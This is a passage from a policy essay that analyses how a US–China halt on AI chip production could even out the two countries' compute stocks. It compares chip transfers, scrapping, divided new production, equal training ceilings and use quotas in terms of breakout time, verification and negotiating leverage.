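As before, the United States starts with 10 units of chips and China with 1, where a unit is 1 million H100-equivalents. Negotiators could move chips from the United States to China, scrap American chips, or let factories make new chips for China alone. To reach r American chips for every Chinese one, they would have to move (10 − r)/(1 + r) units, scrap 10 − r, or make 10/r − 1. The table gives the amounts for parity and for 5:3, the ratio of American to Japanese battle fleets in the 1922 treaty.

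| Method | Units needed for parity | Stocks at parity (US and China) | Units needed for 5:3 | Stocks at 5:3 (US and China) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to China | 4.5 | 5.5 and 5.5 | 3.1 | 6.9 and 4.1 |
| Scrapping US chips | 9 | 1 and 1 | 8.3 | 1.7 and 1 |
| New production for China | 9 | 10 and 10 | 5 | 10 and 6 |

A transfer evens out the stocks with the fewest chips, because each chip moved lowers the American stock and raises the Chinese stock. It leaves the world's total at 11 units. Scrapping to parity cuts the total to 2, which strengthens the pause, while new production raises it to 20, which weakens the pause. Negotiators could also combine methods. If the United States scrapped 5.5 units and transferred another 1.1, it would keep 3.4 to China's 2.1, a ratio of roughly 5:3, and the world's total would fall by half.

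At $30,000 per H100-equivalent, reaching parity would mean transferring $135 billion worth of chips to China or scrapping $270 billion worth. Newer chips cost less for the same computing power, but a halt would make all chips scarcer. Taxpayers would probably cover most of the cost of scrapping, because the US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. China could buy the transferred chips, which would make the American loss mainly strategic. China would also pay for new production, either as a customer or by running its own fabs.

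The three methods have very different effects on how quickly a country could break out. Suppose training a dangerous model took 10^28 operations (an invented figure), and a country could use all its chips for the training at half their peak 8-bit speed. One unit would then perform about 10^21 operations a second. China would need 116 days with its 1 unit, and the United States would need 12 days with its 10. Both would need 21 days after a transfer to parity, 12 after new production, and 116 after scrapping. Real training runs spread over many sites would be slower.

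If the US scrapped some of its chips, China would have nearly ten times as long to notice an American breakout, without shortening the warning the US would have of a Chinese one. A transfer would cut that US warning from 116 days to 21. An American government worried about Chinese cheating should therefore prefer scrapping chips to giving half as many away, though scrapping would leave fewer for its economy.

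### Hidden chips and idle factories

Scrapping depends most on an honest count. If China declared only half of its 1 unit, the United States would scrap down to 0.5 and China would secretly be ahead by 2 to 1. Under a transfer, the same lie would leave China with 5.75 units and the United States with 5.25, an advantage of only about 10%. Estimates of the chips smuggled into China run from 290,000 to 1.6 million, so an error of half a unit is quite possible even if the government doesn't lie.

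Scher and colleagues expect each government to assume that the other is hiding chips. Instead of relying on voluntary declarations, they would have inspectors use sales records, electricity data, intelligence, whistleblowers and inspections on demand. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. If the total is 11 million H100-equivalents, the missing 1.5% would be 165,000. That is 3% of the 5.5 million that each side would hold after a transfer, but about 17% of the 1 million that each would hold after scrapping.

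The methods also differ in how easily either side could undo them. The United States could not recover chips in China unless it had kept a way to disable them. Scrapped chips could be replaced, and the fabs that serve American companies are much more productive than those that serve Chinese ones. At the rates forecast for 2026, Nvidia's suppliers could replace 9 million H100-equivalents in under five months. Chinese firms would make about 430,000 in that time, so the ratio of American to Chinese computing power would go from 1 to 1 back to 7 to 1.

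Equal stocks would therefore protect China for only a few months after the agreement collapsed, unless it also dealt with the fabs. Sealing the surplus American chips in warehouses would be cheaper than scrapping them and easier to reverse. But the owners could unseal and reinstall the chips faster than any fab could make new ones, so Beijing would probably value sealing less than scrapping.

### Dismantling the whole supply chain

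The largest scrapping proposal, from an April 2026 newsletter post, is an international agreement to get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them, and to let countries check on one another. Governments would compensate the companies and buy back chips missing from the records, perhaps for well above market price. The author thinks consumers would give up little except AI, since phones and laptops have improved only slightly in recent years.

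The plan would leave both countries with zero AI chips, so it would not freeze a ratio that China could resent. The author expects the main resistance to come from the United States, which is far ahead in AI hardware and is racing hard toward superintelligence. In the lock-in argument, China is the one that refuses. Both predictions could be right, but about different plans, because the United States would lose ten times as many chips as China under dismantling, while neither country would lose any under a production halt.

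Partial dismantling would not even out the two countries' chip stocks if both gave up the same percentage. If the US had 10 units and China had 1, a 90% cut would leave them with 1 and 0.1, which is still a ratio of 10 to 1. The agreement would have to set the same absolute limit for both countries or require them to dismantle all their chips.

Scher and colleagues considered decommissioning existing chips along with the supply chain. They think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild enough AI infrastructure for a breakout if both were gone, compared with a dangerously short time if the chips remain. They chose to keep the chips so that people could continue using today's AI.

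Hidden chips would also matter more if there were no legal ones. In an online discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan, a reader proposed destroying much of the existing stock of chips, the fabs and the EUV machines, and dispersing the engineers who know how to build them. A member of the project's team replied that this might be as good as their own plan or better, and the exchange left the question open. But a secret project with 100,000 GPUs, which would gain little while its rivals had millions, could gain a decisive advantage if they had almost none.

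### Dividing new production

In *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published on July 9, 2026, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, and the world then builds far more chips under joint supervision. According to Forethought, the US share of computing power falls from 80% before the deal to 35% in 2040, while China's rises from 8% to 20% and all other countries' from 12% to 45%.

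The US share of computing power can shrink without any American company giving up a chip. Total computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, so even with a smaller share, the United States has more than 4,000 times as much as before. Equalizing is politically easier when everyone's stock is growing, but a production halt prevents that growth.

A short period of divided production before a halt could still narrow the US lead considerably. Suppose that the world's stock doubled once more, and that the United States received 35% of the new chips and China 20%. For every 100 chips in the world before the doubling, the American stock would rise from 80 to 115 and China's from 8 to 28, so the ratio would fall from 10:1 to 4.1:1. At the recent growth rate, the doubling would take about seven months. China's own fabs could not make a fifth of the world's new chips, so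 Nvidia and TSMC would have to supply most of China's share. The halt would also begin with twice as many chips in the world.

Forethought objects that the plan would strengthen China, which would nearly catch up in computing power and gain access to everyone's algorithms. If the deal then broke down, China would be in a much better position to win a race. Forethought would like to see versions that preserve more of the present balance. But a halt would lock in that same balance, and an agreement that preserves more of it offers Beijing less.

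Forethought also leans toward a plan much closer to a production halt. Governments would ban new chips and fabs, and let AI improve slowly through better software. Forethought argues mainly that this choice is easier to reverse. If software turned out to be the more dangerous route, governments could bring more chips into use later, though this would take a while. If they built the chips first and changed their minds, they would have to destroy very expensive data centers and factories. Forethought concedes that software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and it isn't sure which route is safer.

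Washington has already debated selling chips to China, which is close to a transfer. In 2025, IFP analyzed a proposal to let Nvidia sell China the B30A, a chip more than 12 times as powerful as the H20. It warned that customers in the United States and elsewhere would get fewer chips if factories could not increase output to match demand. During a production halt, factories would make no new chips, so every chip sold to China would leave one fewer for other buyers.

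### Limits on new data centers

On the Continuations blog, Albert Wenger proposes a limit on new data centers that would let countries other than the United States and China build more, to serve their own populations. He does not specify how the two leading countries would divide their additions. His main aim is to slow the race.

The gap would still narrow if each country added 5 gigawatts of data center capacity. That much power would support about 4.5 million H100-equivalents at the efficiency of OpenAI's data centers at the end of 2025, and 2.4 million at the efficiency of Huawei's Horinger site. The US stock would become 14.5 units and China's 3.4, a ratio of 4.3 to 1. At its forecast 2026 rate of chip output, China would need more than two years to fill its 5 gigawatts, so the ratio would fall slowly unless China could import chips.

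Wenger models the inspections on those for nuclear materials. Wenger would have governments declare data centers of a gigawatt or more, keep accounts of processors and memory, and admit inspectors at short notice. That threshold would miss Huawei's 170-megawatt Horinger site, so the United States would have good reason to ask for a much lower one.

Another proposal, the Secure Chips Agreement, would make a country's supply of chips depend on whether it complied. That could work well on countries without fabs, but it would have less effect on China, which can make about a million H100-equivalents a year. During a universal halt, the only chips to withhold would be replacements for chips that fail. If 9% failed each year, China would need 90,000 replacements for a stock of 1 million, and its own fabs could make those in about a month. The agreement would therefore have to put Chinese fabs under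 joint control before the threat of withholding chips had much effect on China.

### The same training ceiling for both countries

Another approach is to leave the chips where they are and apply the same limits on AI training to both countries. The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. Training OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24 operations, so a company could not legally train it again from scratch. People could keep using existing models.

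The draft allows at most 16 H100s outside a monitored site. Running at half their peak 8-bit speed, they would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. Someone could therefore use them for some unapproved training, but would need a long time to break the ban. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored sites, and tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later take over some of the work.

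China would have formal equality with the United States under the training ceiling and on the executive council that governs the agreement. The two countries would be the council's only members at first. American senators demanded equal numbers after the 1972 missile agreement, and a training ceiling would meet that kind of demand from either side.

The ceiling would still let the side with more chips train more models. If each country used 5% of its chips for training, and each of the largest permitted runs occupied 1,200 H100s for ten days, the United States could complete about 15,000 such runs a year and China about 1,500. Because those runs need approval, the council could remove this difference without moving any chips by issuing the same number of permits to each country.

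Better algorithms would weaken the ceiling over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a training run of 10^22 operations, which needs no approval, would produce a model as good as one trained with 10^24 today. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the transformer, the design behind current language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the algorithm research their draft restricts, which would make that research easier for inspectors and intelligence agencies to monitor.

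### What equal ceilings leave unequal

A training ceiling does not limit how many copies of a finished model a country may run, so the US would still do more work with AI than China, and that advantage could compound. Astral Codex Ten gives an example in which powerful AI lets the American economy grow by 150% a year and China's by 100%. After ten years, the American economy would have grown about nine times as much as China's, enough to threaten China militarily. In the AI Futures Project's plan, governments deal with this by confining the fastest AI-driven growth to special zones that all parties monitor.

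Scher and colleagues concentrate on training because they want governments to act before anyone builds a model that is dangerous to run. They say an agreement would also have to control the use of models if a dangerous one already existed, or one that could do much of the work of AI development. By September 2026 Amodei was alarmed by how much of that work AI was doing. If AI now does much of it, then by the draft's reasoning a ceiling on training alone is no longer enough, and the 10 to 1 difference in running models becomes part of the safety problem.

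Negotiators could put equal limits on particular uses. For example, they could limit each country to half a unit for AI research. Under Gan's square-root assumption, that would eliminate an American advantage of 3.2 to 1 in research speed, while leaving 9.5 American units to serve customers. American companies would lose less income than if they scrapped chips. But inspectors would have to distinguish research from ordinary use, which is harder than counting chips, because a company can use the same model to write business software and to design training experiments.

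These limits on use would end with the agreement. The United States could use all 10 units for forbidden training on the day it withdrew, and in the earlier example it would finish in 12 days, while China would need 116. Limits on use therefore do most to reduce China's disadvantage while both sides comply, and scrapping chips does most to reduce it afterwards. A plan could combine the two, for instance by giving both countries the same training ceiling and research quota and scrapping 5 American units. The ratio would then be 5 to 1, and the American breakout time would rise from 12 days to 23.

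### Would Washington give up its lead?

American policy has mostly aimed to widen the US lead rather than even out the two countries' chips. According to IFP, the Trump administration's export controls are meant to deny powerful AI computing to strategic rivals, and selling the B30A would have departed substantially from them. Many policy analysts want the US to go further. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have only a narrow window to pull ahead.

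The US government has written quotas for computing power before, but for the opposite purpose. The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework in its last days, and Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* calls it the most comprehensive American attempt so far to regulate the world's access to computing power. The framework capped the chips that many countries could import and required large American cloud companies to keep at least half of their AI computing in the United States. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would scrap the framework. This suggests that officials can draw up national quotas without much trouble, but that Beijing should not expect such rules to survive a change of president unless something stronger protects them.

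AI companies would resist too. Anthropic, which warns about the dangers of AI more than most of its competitors, has published a plan for keeping America ahead in 2028. The plan relies on tight chip export controls, which the company considers very successful so far. In its view, Chinese laboratories have stayed close only through talent, loopholes in the controls and large-scale copying from American models. Anthropic is therefore unlikely to support giving China 4.5 million chips.

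The AI Futures Project expects the same resistance. An unofficial *Executive summary* of its scenario on Substack quotes the project as predicting strong opposition from the leading AI companies, because power would otherwise concentrate in their hands. The scenario overcomes this opposition by assuming an unusually wise American government. One commenter asked how a real president would persuade his political and business supporters to give up power permanently, and what would stop them from accusing China of using the deal to slow America down.

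In general, the side that is falling behind wants a deal more. Below the critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the critic doubted that China would see any need for the scenario's deal, since it leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and many other technologies. Someone replying from the scenario's side conceded that the case for Chinese interest would be much weaker if China caught up, but added that the United States would then have more reason to want a deal.

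If that is right, the two governments may seldom want to equalize at the same time. While the American lead is growing, Washington has little reason to do so, and by the time Chinese growth gives it one, Beijing may no longer need the offer. Fear of losing control of AI could bring them together, because it gives both a reason to stop regardless of who is ahead. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported before the leaders' September meeting that concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of their agenda. The think tank did not expect a slowdown, but it did not rule one out.

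Of these remedies, Washington would probably find an equal training ceiling the easiest to accept. American companies would keep their chips and most of their customers, although the country would lose its technological lead. A transfer would be the hardest to defend at home, because the president would have to explain why chips that American companies had paid for were strengthening a rival. Scrapping would be expensive, but critics could not accuse it of giving China chips.

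### Concessions before and within an agreement

According to a reply on an online forum for effective altruists, evening out the chips before negotiating a halt would remove China's reason to sign, even though the aim is to make the halt more acceptable to China. A country that is behind accepts limits partly because they stop its rival from pulling further ahead. Once it has caught up, it can race on equal terms.

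The earlier figures show how much the order matters. China values a race at 50 and a halt with a 10-to-1 US lead at 40. Suppose parity would raise the value of a halt to 55. If Washington hands over 4.5 units only after China has signed and stopped its fabs, China signs, because it values that halt more than a race. If Washington hands them over first, a race also becomes more attractive, because China would start it with 5.5 units instead of 1. If China values that race at 65, it takes the chips and refuses the halt.

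The objection assumes that China wants a halt mainly for its effect on the balance of power. If Beijing also fears catastrophe, it might sign even after receiving the chips. In the same example, China would prefer a halt that removed the danger completely to a race worth 65 if it thought the race had more than a 15% chance of ending in disaster. But if China were that afraid, it might have signed for less, in which case Washington would have given away more than it needed to.

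A concession made as part of an agreement has the opposite weakness, because China has to stop its fabs before it knows the chips will arrive. The two sides could reduce this risk by proceeding in steps, with inspectors confirming each one. Whether the US transfers chips or scraps them then affects when China gets most of the benefit.

| Share of the plan completed | Ratio if the US transfers 4.5 units | Ratio if the US scraps 9 units |
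|---|---|---|
| None | 10 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| One-third | 3.4 to 1 | 7 to 1 |
| Two-thirds | 1.75 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| All | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

A transfer improves China's position quickly, so Beijing could take the first third of the chips and then quit the deal with most of what it wanted. With scrapping, more of China's gain comes at the end, which gives Beijing a reason to keep its fabs closed but also means it would miss much of that gain if Washington stopped early. A mixed plan could begin with a small transfer to show good faith and continue with scrapping.

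The main concession Washington could offer at the start, in return for China's signature, is to relax export controls, because access to Nvidia's chips is worth a great deal to China while fabs are running. Selling the chips beforehand would use up part of that leverage. If China bought 2 million H100-equivalents from stocks that would otherwise go to American customers, the ratio would fall from 10 to 1 to about 2.7 to 1 before talks began.

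Much of this leverage would disappear as soon as a universal halt began, because there would be no new AI chips to sell. The controls would still apply to used chips and to equipment for making ordinary processors. They could also help hold the agreement together. Scher and colleagues would direct export controls mainly at countries outside it, so China would avoid them by joining and face them again if it left.

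Sealed storage is a middle option between the two kinds of concession. Before signing, the United States could put 4.5 units in a warehouse under joint seal and promise to release them to China in stages after China's fabs stopped. The ratio of US to Chinese chips in use would immediately fall to 5.5 to 1, and the income American companies lost by idling their chips would show that the offer was serious. China would receive no chips until it complied, and if the talks failed, the owners could use their chips again.
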